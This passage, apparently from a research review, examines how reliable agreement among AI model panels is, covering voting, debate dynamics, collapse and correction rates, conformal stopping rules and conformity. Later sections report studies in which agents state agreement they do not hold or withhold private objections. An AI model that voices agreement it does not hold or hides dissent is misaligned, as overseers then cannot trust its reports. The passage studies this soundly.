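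*LLMs as a Jury* makes a stronger case for panels of different models. In its main experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote twelve solutions to each problem, and Liu compared several methods of picking the best one. Self-consistency chose the most common answer. Another method had a single model score each solution. The cross-model method had other models solve the problem separately and chose the solution whose answer the most models had reached. As an upper limit, Liu included an "oracle" that picks a correct solution whenever there is one.

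On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, self-consistency was right 36.7 per cent of the time, the scoring method 30.0 per cent and the cross-model method 56.7 per cent. The cross-model method equalled the oracle's score. It also came first on the other six question sets, although it led self-consistency by only 2.6 points on GPQA and 0.5 on school arithmetic. On the four sets where Liu compared it with models trained to grade solutions, it matched or beat all of them.

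The majority answer from 32 samples of Qwen3-235B scored 43.3 per cent on the 2024 competition, while one answer each from four different models scored 70.0 per cent. Some of that gain could come from including better models rather than different ones. When Liu compared panels of equal average accuracy, a gain of 12 to 17 points remained on the 2024 problems, but it almost disappeared on the 2025 problems and on GPQA. Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three points and the size of the advantage is uncertain.

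The table shows how often the four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) were right when they all agreed.

| Question set | Panel right on all questions | Panel unanimous | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
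| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% (10 problems) |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% (6 problems) |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

Unanimous answers were almost always right on competition mathematics, but about a quarter or more were wrong on science and general knowledge. The GPQA figure rests on only 26 unanimous answers, six of which were marked wrong. Liu inspected those six and found that two were correct answers in a form the grading software did not recognise. The overall scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro are also surprisingly low for models this strong, so the grading or the prompt may have lowered them.

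Agreement was also a useful sign that a computer program would pass its final tests. Liu ran the four models' programs on the same inputs and counted them as agreeing if their outputs matched. When all four agreed, the program passed 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with 52.9 per cent when they split.

### Why the findings differ

The errors of the panels that did well were at least as correlated as those of the panels that did poorly. The average correlation between models from different developers was 0.47 on MATH-500 and 0.46 on GPQA, yet 0.5 per cent of unanimous answers were wrong on MATH-500 and 23 per cent on GPQA. Kohli's judges, whose results look discouraging, were less correlated than the models on either benchmark.

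Differences in question difficulty explain much of the contrast. A panel that is right on 37 per cent of questions has many more chances to be unanimously wrong than one that is right on 96 per cent. The medical questions followed the same pattern, with by far the highest rate on the expert set.

How often a panel is unanimously wrong also depends on which wrong answers are available. The panel scored about the same on the 2025 AIME (43 per cent) as on MMLU-Pro (46 per cent), but it was unanimously wrong on none of the AIME problems and 14.3 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions. At the MMLU-Pro rate, it would have been unanimously wrong on about four of the 30 AIME problems. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so models that make different mistakes usually end up with different numbers. On MMLU-Pro, they choose from at most ten options, and Liu estimates that three-quarters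 of wrong answers went to the most popular wrong option. A longer list of options therefore gives little protection if one wrong option is especially tempting.

It may also matter that Liu's models solved each problem themselves, whereas the judges assessed text that someone else had written. Superficial features of that text can sway all the judges in the same direction. When Kohli had the nine judges compare pairs of responses, all nine leaned towards whichever response came first, despite an instruction to ignore the order. Models that solve a problem from scratch avoid this influence, but they can still make the same mistakes as each other, as happened in the leaderboard survey and with Liu's models on MMLU-Pro.

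Finally, the studies differ in what they count as a correct answer. Mathematics problems have provable answers, but many of Kohli's sentence pairs don't. At least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs, so on many of the others a "wrong" unanimous vote may be a reasonable reading. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the errors, however, because even on those 179 pairs the nine judges' votes were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

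In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI judges agreed much less when they had no answer key. Three judges checked whether reviews had caught errors that researchers had planted in scientific papers. They had a list of the planted errors and voted almost identically, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.93. A second panel of three judges had to decide without a list whether other criticisms were valid, and their correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58. Developers most need panels for tasks without an answer key, but nobody can easily measure how often a unanimous panel is wrong on those tasks.

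Kohli and Liu seem to conflict partly because they compare panels with different things. Kohli compares a panel with its best member, which the panel never clearly beats, and with an ideal panel of independent judges, which does much better. Liu compares a panel with repeated samples of one model, and the panel does better. Liu also accepts that voting doesn't beat the strongest member when the models differ greatly in skill, though a developer often doesn't know in advance which model is strongest.

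### How much unanimity adds

Odds make it easier to compare the value of a unanimous vote across studies. The odds that the majority of Kohli's panel was right were about 2.6 to 1 over all the sentence pairs and 10 to 1 when the panel was unanimous, so unanimity multiplied the odds by about 4. For the simulated independent judges, whose majority would be right 94 per cent of the time, the multiplier would be more than 300. In Liu's results the multiplier was about 2 on school arithmetic, 3 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on GPQA and 9 on MATH-500. It cannot be calculated for the two AIME sets, which had no unanimous errors.

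With a multiplier this small, the reliability of a unanimous answer depends heavily on how accurate the panel was to begin with. A multiplier of 5 raises a 95 per cent chance of being right to 99 per cent, but it raises 50 per cent only to 83 and 20 per cent only to 56. On a very hard set of questions, unanimity can therefore make an answer more likely to be right even though a large share of the unanimous answers are still wrong.

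These multipliers come from panels of different models and may not be the same for copies of one model. Copies share more errors, but their agreement can still be a useful measure of confidence. Liu found that on the 2024 AIME problems, agreement among copies separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement among different models did, even though the copies were right less often.

A hospital can use its own records in the same way. If its panel is right on 70 per cent of difficult drug questions, and unanimity multiplies the odds of being right by 4 as it did for Kohli's judges, then a verdict of 8 out of 8 is right about 90 per cent of the time. A formula that assumes eight independent voters with the same accuracy would give 99.9 per cent.

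## What discussion does to a vote

Most of the votes described so far were first votes, from models that had not seen one another's answers. Models that discuss their answers can check one another's work, but they can also come to agree without the answer becoming any more likely to be right. Suppose the hospital's eight copies disagree at first, read one another's reasons and then all vote for option B. The doctor may trust this result more than a unanimous first vote because the copies have checked one another's work.

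### Agreement without progress

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured the benefit of discussion separately from the benefit of having several answers. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven test sets, ranging from arithmetic to professional medicine, and then debated for up to five rounds. On average, the best form of debate was more accurate than a single copy but less accurate than a majority vote taken before any debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy was right 72 per cent of the time, debate 74 per cent and the vote 77 per cent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62, 70 and 72 per cent.

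To explain this, Choi and colleagues model each copy's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer, which behave like balls in an urn. A copy's urn might hold three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. To answer, the copy draws a ball at random, gives the answer on it and puts it back. After each round, it adds one ball for each copy's answer, including its own.

Let $p_t$ be the share of balls for the right answer, $A$ the total number of balls and $N$ the number of copies. If all the urns are alike, the copies give $N p_t$ right answers on average, so the expected share after the next update is

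$$E[p_{t+1}] = \frac{A\,p_t + N\,p_t}{A + N} = p_t.$$

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Another example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but has an expected change of zero in each round. In this model, some debates strengthen a copy's belief in the right answer and others weaken it, and the two effects cancel on average.

The martingale result is about a single copy's belief, and the group's vote can still change. The table follows five copies that each start with the urn above.

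| | First vote | After one round of debate |
|---|---|---|
| One copy is right | 60% | 60% |
| The majority is right | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| All five agree | 8.8% | 12.3% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 88.4% | 84.5% |

After the first round, each of the five copies has added the same five balls to its urn. If the first vote happened to favour the wrong answer, every urn then holds a larger share of balls for that answer, so the copies are more likely to choose it in the next round. Unanimity becomes more common and less reliable, although no copy has become less accurate on average. If real copies behaved like this, a doctor should trust eight matching votes after a debate slightly less than eight matching first votes.

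The proof requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition. The condition can fail when each copy reads only its neighbours in a ring, or when the agents are different models with different starting beliefs.

### The round-by-round accuracies

As evidence for the model, Choi and colleagues report the average accuracy of the five copies in each of five debate rounds, which they describe as essentially flat. That description fits Qwen2.5-7B's results on medical questions, where accuracy stayed at 80 per cent, and on commonsense questions, where it rose from 82 to 83 per cent. But accuracy fell from 77 to 73 per cent on school mathematics and from 49 to 40 per cent on formal logic.

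The largest change may have come before these figures begin. Single copies of Qwen2.5-7B got 81 per cent of the arithmetic questions right, but the debating copies were at 54 per cent in round 1. If round 1 is the first round after the copies read one another's answers, as the low figure suggests, that first exchange caused most of the loss in accuracy, and such a drop would not be expected in a martingale.

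A more direct test gave better support. The researchers ran the next round of debates on formal logic five times from the same starting point and averaged the results. In all six comparisons, accuracy after the round was within 2.3 percentage points of accuracy before it.

The comparison between debate and voting also depends on how software extracts the answers. With an extraction method from earlier research, debate beat voting on school mathematics by 75 per cent to 67. When the prompt told each copy to state its final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94 per cent to 89. Debate's advantage in earlier studies may therefore have come partly from answers that were easier for software to read.

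Choi and colleagues also prove a version of Condorcet's theorem for questions with several options. Like the original, it fails for copies that share a bias, and in the urn model, debate leaves their average belief in the wrong answer unchanged. Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2024. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (Kim and Torr, 2025) summarises their work as finding that agents with similar designs or training data reinforce one another's responses, so debate strengthens a shared error and a majority can dominate even when it is systematically wrong.

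### What a closed discussion cannot add

If eight copies read a medical article once and then debate without seeing it again, a detail that none of them mentions in the first round is lost to the later ones. Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, turns this observation into a theorem. Let $E$ be the evidence and $O^t$ everything the agents write in round $t$. Their mutual information $I(E;O^t)$ measures, in bits, how much the text reveals about the evidence. If each round depends only on the previous round and the model's weights, then

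$$I(E;O^{t+1}) \le I(E;O^t).$$

The result follows from the data processing inequality, the standard theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source. A vote among $K$ options carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits of that information, or about 3.3 bits for ten options, however long the article was.

Shin tested the idea on 300 scientific claims, each with evidence for the agents to use. One form of debate kept 88 per cent of the accuracy that the model had without debate, but a score for how well the evidence supported the reasoning fell by 43 per cent. A procedure that went back to the evidence in every round recovered 98 per cent of the original score. Software calculates this score, which is hard to check against human judgement because the people who rated the reasoning agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

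The theorem limits information about the evidence, but discussion can still improve accuracy. If one of three copies finds a valid proof and the other two make the same mistake, the majority vote is wrong even though the right answer is in the first round's text. A second round can recover the right answer without new information about the question. Copies can also contribute knowledge from their training that they left out of their first answers.

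The theorem also does not apply if the software shows the evidence again in each round. Choi and colleagues' prompt does this, because it repeats the question every time and the question is the only evidence in a closed-book exam. The theorem is a good reason to keep the medical article in every prompt, but it cannot explain why debate did worse than voting in their experiments.

### How a small bias can take over a group

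In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) explains how debate could strengthen a shared error. The explanation uses the magnet rule that described groups choosing between two meaningless options, and adds a bias. If $m_t$ is the group's average opinion in round $t$, from $-1$ to $+1$, then in a large group

$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{\lambda z\, m_t + b}{T}\right).$$

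Here $b$ is each agent's own leaning towards one option, $\lambda$ is its tendency to conform, $z$ is the number of other agents it reads, and $T$ is the amount of randomness, which Okawa controls through the model's temperature.

When $b/T = 0.1$, an agent on its own picks the favoured option 55 per cent of the time. If $\lambda z/T = 2$, the option's expected share grows from 55 per cent to 65, 80, 93 and 97 per cent over four rounds of discussion. If $\lambda z/T = 0.5$, it levels off at about 60 per cent. The threshold for $\lambda z/T$ is again near 1, and above it even a very weak bias can lead to near-unanimity. In a panel of three to ten agents, chance makes this threshold less sharp.

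Okawa tested the prediction on tasks with no right answer, such as choosing between the symbols O and I, or deciding whether Jane or John should do a stereotypically female job. Groups with weak biases became nearly unanimous within a few rounds at low temperatures, but usually not at high ones. In a more realistic test, copies of GPT-4.1 Nano chose shares for an investment portfolio. At low temperatures they quickly settled on portfolios dominated by American companies, and their returns suffered.

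Changing the temperature does not isolate the effect of conformity, because $T$ also divides the bias in the equation. At a lower temperature, a model repeats its favourite answer more often even if it never reads anyone else's. When Okawa fitted the equation to the debates about gender, the GPT models' conformity came out negative, meaning they tended to move away from the others' choices. Llama and DeepSeek models fitted the explanation better.

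Mixing models weakens the consensus for two reasons. Different models may lean in opposite directions, so their biases partly cancel. They also respond to a majority with different strengths, so the group's members no longer all shift at the same threshold. Three-agent panels of a single model ended with average opinions between $-0.7$ and $0.5$, depending on the model and the bias that Okawa added. Panels that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek stayed between $-0.5$ and $0.2$.

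The same mechanism can strengthen a correct answer. Okawa's full equation adds any tendency towards the truth to the bias, and discussion amplifies the sum. Copies that lean slightly towards the right drug may end up agreeing on it for the same reason that other copies agree on a stereotype.

### Collapses and corrections

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) compares votes before and after discussion to find out which way discussion pushes real panels. Each panel was three copies of the same model, run at slightly different temperatures. The copies answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, first alone and then in three rounds of debate. The paper counts a collapse when an initially correct majority ends up wrong, and a correction when an initially wrong one ends up right.

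They illustrate the method with 200 questions that went to copies of the model GLM-4.6.

| | Final majority right | Final majority wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First majority right | 146 | 6 (collapses) | 152 |
| First majority wrong | 5 (corrections) | 43 | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Accuracy fell only from 76.0 to 75.5 per cent, but 11 majorities switched between right and wrong, which the accuracies alone don't show.

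Across 6,925 debates with six models, Li and colleagues recorded 253 collapses. In 59 per cent of them, the group first lost its correct majority in the first round. Four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) accounted for 6,525 of the debates. They produced 251 of the collapses, but also 804 corrections.

One way to prevent collapses is to freeze the first vote and ignore whatever the copies say afterwards. For the four small models, freezing every vote would have prevented all 251 collapses but lost all 804 corrections, a net loss of 553 correct answers, or 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. Freezing would be worthwhile only to someone who considered a collapse at least 3.2 times as bad as a missed correction.

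These models had plenty of errors to correct, because only about 48 per cent of their first majorities were right. Debate overturned roughly 8 per cent of the correct majorities and 24 per cent of the others. If $a$ is the accuracy of the first vote, $c$ the collapse rate and $k$ the correction rate, debate helps when

$$k(1-a) > c\,a, \quad \text{or} \quad a < \frac{k}{c+k}.$$

With $c = 0.08$ and $k = 0.24$, the break-even point is 75 per cent. At these rates, a panel already right on 90 per cent of questions would lose accuracy by debating. But better models usually have lower collapse rates. GPT-5.4-mini lost only one of its 143 correct majorities and corrected 10 of the 57 wrong ones.

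The researchers also looked for rules that would freeze only the risky debates. One rule was based on how easily each model changed its answer in a test before the debate. Every version that would have frozen any debates failed to improve accuracy on the models used to tune the rule, so the final version never froze any. Another rule froze a vote when the first round of debate changed the majority. It gained 18 correct answers on one set of debates, but lost one when the researchers reran four of the models with a different setting.

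### Differences between models

The table shows how often debate overturned a correct first majority in each model family. Several families have only one model in the table, so their figures may not represent the rest of the family.

| Family | Models tested | Correct majorities lost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0% |
| Google | 2 | 0.3% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1.5% |
| Anthropic | 1 | 2.2% |
| Qwen | 6 | 25.1% (about 4% after a rerun) |
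| Meta | 1 | 8.5% |
| Phi | 1 | 10.2% |

The first figure for Qwen is misleading because four of its models seem to have run out of space while reasoning, before stating a final answer, and the software then guessed an answer from the unfinished text. Their collapse rates were between 22 and 48 per cent, but fell to between 2.4 and 6.5 per cent when Li and colleagues reran them with the long reasoning turned off.

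Models from one family can also differ widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2.2 per cent of its correct majorities, while Claude Haiku 4.5, tested separately, lost 11.2 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers about equally often, but Llama's collapse rate was four times as high, so the frequency of revision doesn't fully explain the differences between models.

Among a single model's debates, a split first vote was the best warning of a collapse. Li and colleagues compared pairs of debates that both began with a correct majority, one of which later collapsed. The debate that collapsed had the more divided first vote in 88 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half. But corrections also often start from a split vote, so a split does not show whether to stop the discussion.

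### Revising alone

A copy in a debate sees the other copies' answers and also gets another attempt at the question. To separate these two effects, Li and colleagues ran a follow-up in which some copies saw only their own previous answer before revising it. These copies started from the same first answers as the copies that debated.

Revising alone was 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points less accurate than debate in 12 comparisons. Debate also produced more correct answers in all 11 tested combinations of model and question set in which the models reasoned at length before answering, although in four the difference could have been due to chance.

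But much of debate's advantage came from breaking ties. Three copies that revise alone often end with three different answers, which the main comparison counts as wrong. When the researchers instead gave each tie the average score from picking one of the tied answers at random, the 12 differences shrank to between 1.6 points in favour of debate and 0.4 points against it. Debate more often got the copies to settle on one answer, but that answer was only slightly more likely to be right than a random pick from the tied ones. This comparison doesn't show whether the copies that gave way had been persuaded.

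Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, from low to medium reduced both collapses and corrections. On 2,000 questions, collapses fell from 43 to 33 and corrections from 78 to 49. The accuracy of the first vote rose from 69 to 75 per cent, so discussion had fewer errors to correct.

### When to act on a consensus

Many systems end a debate as soon as all the agents agree, and then act on the answer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, tested how safe this is with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B. The models gave four rounds of answers to 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions. They disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of those (23.9 per cent) they eventually unanimously agreed on a wrong answer. The rate was 12 per cent in mathematics and 35 per cent in law.

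Discussion did not necessarily cause those 469 errors. The models tend to disagree on harder questions, and the figure includes cases where most of them were wrong from the start. Debate gave more accurate answers than the study's other methods, including a vote without discussion.

How a vote became unanimous still matters a great deal to someone reading the result. Of the questions on which the models agreed from the start, about 5 per cent ended in a unanimous wrong answer. By the last round, 97 per cent of votes were unanimous, and 15 per cent of those were wrong. Unanimity by then therefore multiplied the odds of a correct answer by at most 1.24, compared with about 4 for Kohli's nine judges, who never talked to one another.

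Wang and colleagues therefore propose a different rule for deciding when to act, using a method called conformal prediction. Each model outputs a probability for every option, and the system averages these across models. For each question in a set with known answers, the system calculates a score of 1 minus the average probability of the right answer, so a high score means the panel gave the right answer little support. It then sets a threshold $\hat{q}$ that about 95 per cent of the scores do not exceed.

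For a new question, the system keeps every option whose average probability is at least $1-\hat{q}$. If only one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses between them, and if none remains, a person reviews the whole question. As long as new questions resemble the old ones, the options kept will include the right answer at least 95 per cent of the time. This holds even if the models are bad at estimating probabilities, because the threshold is based on their performance on questions with known answers.

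In the last round, this rule sent about 39 per cent of the unanimous answers to a person for review, including 82 per cent of the wrong ones and 32 per cent of the right ones. The error rate was about 4 per cent among the rest, compared with 15 per cent among all unanimous answers. In law the rule was of little practical use, because it kept nearly seven of the ten options on average and sent almost every question to a person.

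The 95 per cent guarantee covers all questions together, so it can hold even if the rule misses most unanimous errors. In mathematics, for example, the rule caught just 11 per cent of them. The panel was unanimously wrong on only about 5 per cent of the questions, so the rule could miss nearly all of those errors and still come close to its target. The guarantee also holds only for a round chosen in advance. It does not apply to a system that stops at the first round with a single remaining option, because the choice of round then depends on the answers.

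A much simpler rule worked about as well. It acted only if the average probability of the top answer was at least 95 per cent, and it held back 79 per cent of the wrong unanimous answers and 27 per cent of the right ones. Both rules use the uncertainty in the models' probabilities, which a vote count leaves out. Neither can catch an error that all the models make with high confidence, and copies of one model may make such errors more often than these three different models did.

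### Where the martingale assumptions fail

If debate is a martingale, corrections shouldn't exceed collapses by 553. Under the urn model, corrections can slightly outnumber collapses on hard questions, because a noisy second vote will sometimes overturn a wrong majority by luck. In the example above, the majority's accuracy fell by 1.6 points when each copy started with a 60 per cent chance of being right. By symmetry, it would rise by 1.6 points if that chance were 40 per cent, which is much less than the 8.5 points in Li and colleagues' data.

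The urn model's assumption that only the number of votes matters is the one most likely to fail. In the model, a copy adds one ball for each answer, whether a valid proof or a bad guess supports it. Real copies also read the reasons. If they find sound arguments more convincing than faulty ones, right answers gain more supporters than their numbers alone would give them, and the average belief drifts towards the truth. Choi and colleagues showed how large this drift could be by preventing any copy that reached the right answer from changing it. In debates on formal logic, this raised the accuracy of the vote after five rounds from 50 to 68 per cent. No real system can do this, since it would need to know the answers already, but copies that recognise good arguments may achieve part of the effect.

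The urn model also leaves out further thinking, because its copies change their beliefs only by counting votes, whereas a real copy works through the question again. For gpt-oss-20b at low effort, debate raised the number of correct majorities by 81 out of 2,000. Revising alone raised it by 55, so a second attempt can account for about two-thirds of the gain. Most of the other models, however, gained little or nothing from revising alone.

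Ties account for another part. The martingale describes beliefs, but accuracy depends on whether the panel reaches a majority. In the 11 tests with long reasoning, accuracy rose in ten and stayed the same in the other, even though collapses outnumbered corrections by 322 to 281. One model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, produced half of the collapses. Accuracy rose because many first votes had no majority, and discussion often settled these on the right answer. In the main set of 6,925 debates, the researchers broke ties alphabetically, so some of the 804 corrections may have begun as ties in which a wrong answer came first alphabetically.

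This may also help explain why Choi and colleagues saw no benefit from debate. They used five copies, and most of their multiple-choice questions had four or five options, so their first votes rarely lacked a clear winner. Three copies choosing among as many as ten options are more likely to split three ways, which gives discussion more ties to break. But a developer can also break ties by taking more first votes. Three copies that answer once and then debate for three rounds produce 12 answers, and the same number of calls to the model could produce 12 independent first votes. Li and colleagues did not compare debate with a vote of that size.

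## Persuasion, conformity and withheld disagreement

Suppose one of the hospital's eight copies first chooses option C, then reads the other answers and writes, "I agree that B is best." Counts of collapses and corrections show that its vote changed, but not why. Another copy may have persuaded it by pointing out that C reacts badly with a medicine the patient already takes. It may have switched only because the other seven chose B, which is conformity. Or it may be the only copy with a blood test result that rules out B, and because it never mentioned the result, the group loses that fact as well as a dissenting vote.

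The sentence in the transcript is the same in each case, so a developer has to vary what the copy sees to tell the cases apart. The developer can show it the argument without the votes, or seven votes without any reasons, and check whether either is enough to make it switch. To find a withheld fact, the developer can compare the documents the copy received with the messages it sent, then give the missing fact to the whole group and see whether the vote changes.

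Researchers can also test whether a person was persuaded or merely conformed by asking for a private answer afterwards, since a persuaded person remembers the argument. This works less well with an AI agent, which has the argument only while the text is in its context. If the software removes the discussion, even a persuaded agent may return to its original answer. If the discussion stays, the agent can still see the other agents' votes and may still be conforming to them.

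### What Asch's participants believed

The psychologist Solomon Asch studied the difference between public agreement and private belief in experiments published in 1951 and 1956. Each participant said aloud which of several lines matched another in length. The rest of the group secretly worked for Asch and, on 12 rounds, unanimously gave a wrong answer. According to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*, participants gave the same wrong answer about a third of the time on these rounds, and three-quarters did so at least once. The article concludes that most of those who yielded privately knew the majority was wrong.

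Asch's interviews were more mixed. He asked participants whether a ruler would have proved them right when they disagreed with the group. Among those who never followed the majority, 87 per cent thought so, compared with 41 per cent of those who followed it on 8 to 11 rounds. Some who yielded said they had not wanted to seem odd. Others had begun to suspect their own eyesight and gave the majority the benefit of the doubt. A very few insisted that all their answers had looked right to them.

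Psychologists distinguish normative influence, where people conform to fit in, from informational influence, where they conform because they think others may know better. Both can lead to the same wrong answer, but only normative influence involves saying something one doesn't believe.

Dolan reports that Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia repeated Asch's conformity test with AI models. Models that always answered correctly on their own began to give wrong answers when the prompt said that a group had chosen those answers. They went along with the group more often when the prompt called its members "scientists" or "judges" than when it called them "kids" or "chatbots". An agent that treats others' answers as evidence would do the same, so the result doesn't show that the models were trying to fit in.

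*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tests whether models conform without a group. Six small open models answered a question, saw six lines that all asserted the same wrong answer, and were asked again. When the lines had no named speaker, the models abandoned 66.5 per cent of their correct answers, compared with 10.3 per cent when the prompt only asked them to double-check. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered the figure to 57.4 per cent, and attributing them to a panel of experts raised it to 79.4 per cent. Most of the effect therefore came from the repeated answer itself, which suggests informational influence. If researchers show a model a wrong majority and count every changed answer as social pressure, they will greatly overstate that pressure.

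### Sorting the changes in a debate

Agents also change their answers when nobody has contradicted them. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using five copies of GPT-4o that separately answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. The researchers took 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, giving 5,200 first answers, and ran three separate tests from each answer. The copy reconsidered its answer alone in the first test, after seeing the other copies' answers in the second, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning in the third.

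| What the copy did | Cases | Share | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37% | 727 | 452 |
| Held firm alone, but adopted another copy's answer after seeing the answers | 960 | 18% | 349 | 295 |
| Held firm in both tests, but adopted another copy's answer after reading the reasoning | 487 | 9% | 146 | 166 |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 3% | | |
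| Never changed | 1,687 | 32% | | |

The remaining changes in the first three rows replaced one wrong answer with another. Hao and colleagues call the cases in the second row strict conformity. They make up 29 per cent of the 3,277 cases in which the copy kept its answer when alone.

The changes in the third row come closest to persuasion, but they improved accuracy no more than conformity did. Copies that changed their answers only after reading the reasoning went from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right, though the difference is small enough to be chance. These copies had already resisted the bare answers, so they are not typical of all agents that read an argument. They also never saw the reasoning without the answers, so the test can't establish that the reasoning alone would have changed their answers.

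Some of the conformity in the table may be random. When the researchers sent GPT-4o the same science questions three times with nothing changed, 22.4 per cent of the pairs of answers differed. A copy that kept its answer in one test could have switched to another copy's answer in the next by chance.

Following the others could help a copy only if at least one of them was right. Of the copies that started with a wrong answer and kept it when reconsidering alone, 49 per cent had no correct answer among the others to adopt. When a correct answer was available, copies switched to it at a rate of 33 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for copies that started right and switched to a wrong answer, after adjusting for how many others shared the copy's first answer. Even so, the majority vote scored 77.35 per cent whether the copies read one another's reasoning or each reconsidered alone, and reading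 one another's reasoning used 57 per cent more tokens.

An argument can also persuade without being sound. In another test, the researchers used 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them, and had a single peer give a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted it 64 per cent of the time when the peer gave no reasons, 78 per cent when the peer added general text that didn't help solve the problem, and 87 per cent when the peer gave a plausible but false explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less likely to adopt the answer with general text than with no reasons, but all three models tested adopted it more often with a false explanation than with general text. So even when an argument explains how an answer spread, someone still has to check whether the argument is sound.

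### Agreement in words

An agent's stated agreement is a poor guide to whether it has changed its position. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions with no right answer, and prompted them to be friendly, neutral or hostile in each reply. The models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71 to 96 per cent of friendly replies, depending on the group, and in 10 to 19 per cent of hostile ones. Yet in every type of group, members ended with the option they had started with in more than 90 per cent of comparisons. The tone instructions affected the models' stated agreement far more than their choices.

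Conversely, agents can object privately but go along publicly. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) simulated meetings of 20 agents about a policy, such as returning to the office five days a week. The prompt made 16 of them opponents and four supporters. Each agent gave a private opinion before the group discussion began. Across eight models, 64 to 94 per cent of the opponents did not express opposition in the discussion.

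The scoring counted neutral remarks as conformity, but a comparison with human ratings suggested that it underestimated conformity overall by about 12 percentage points. The prompt is a bigger concern because it told opponents that they wanted to fit in and not be difficult. When YS removed that instruction and the suggestion that most people supported the policy, the conformity rate was still 52 to 92 per cent. But the prompt also gave the agents their opinions, so they may just have been playing people who keep quiet in meetings. The private question came before the discussion, so it can't show whether an agent still objected afterwards.

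### Reading an unstated premise

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for disagreement in a model's internal activity at the moment it stated the majority's answer. They used two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?" To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out that the country is Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions.

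The model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the cases it got right. Three scripted agents then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. Just before the model began its second answer, the researchers examined several layers with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates what words a layer's activity is preparing the model to produce. The lens ranks every token in the model's vocabulary of at least 128,000 tokens. The researchers recorded how often the unstated premise (Spain) ranked in the top 100, and subtracted how often an unrelated entity of the same type did. The score would be 1 if the premise always ranked in the top 100 and the unrelated entity never did, and 0 if both did equally often.

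In a second version, the software replaced the model's first answer with "(answer submitted)", so the model could no longer see it. The scores in the table cover only cases where the model gave in.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score, visible | Premise score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
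| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

When the first answer was visible, the premise was clearly present in three of the four models after they adopted the majority's answer. Qwen3.5-4B had the highest score, 0.85, but that score comes from only 54 cases because the model rarely adopted the majority's answer.

When its first answer was hidden, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89 per cent of questions instead of 8, although it had answered every one correctly on its own. Its apparent independence came largely from being able to see its earlier answer. Llama, however, gave in less often when its first answer was hidden. A developer who drops old answers from the prompt to save space could therefore make a panel that holds out give in, or the reverse, without changing the model or the question.

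Ni and Zou stress that they measured whether a model represents a premise, not whether it believes it. A model that reads a question about the Sagrada Familia may work out "Spain" because the question mentions the church. The premise was also present when the model had given no first answer, so it need not be left over from an earlier opinion. On average, the models that gave in also represented the premise behind the majority's answer, such as Italy for Rome. Finding Spain in a model's activity therefore doesn't show that the model rejects Rome.

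A low premise score is just as hard to interpret. In another test, a coordinator ordered the models to state a particular wrong answer regardless of what they believed. They nearly always obeyed. Nobody had tried to persuade them, but the premise score still fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other three models. Since an order alone can lower the score this much, a low score is not a sign that a model was persuaded.

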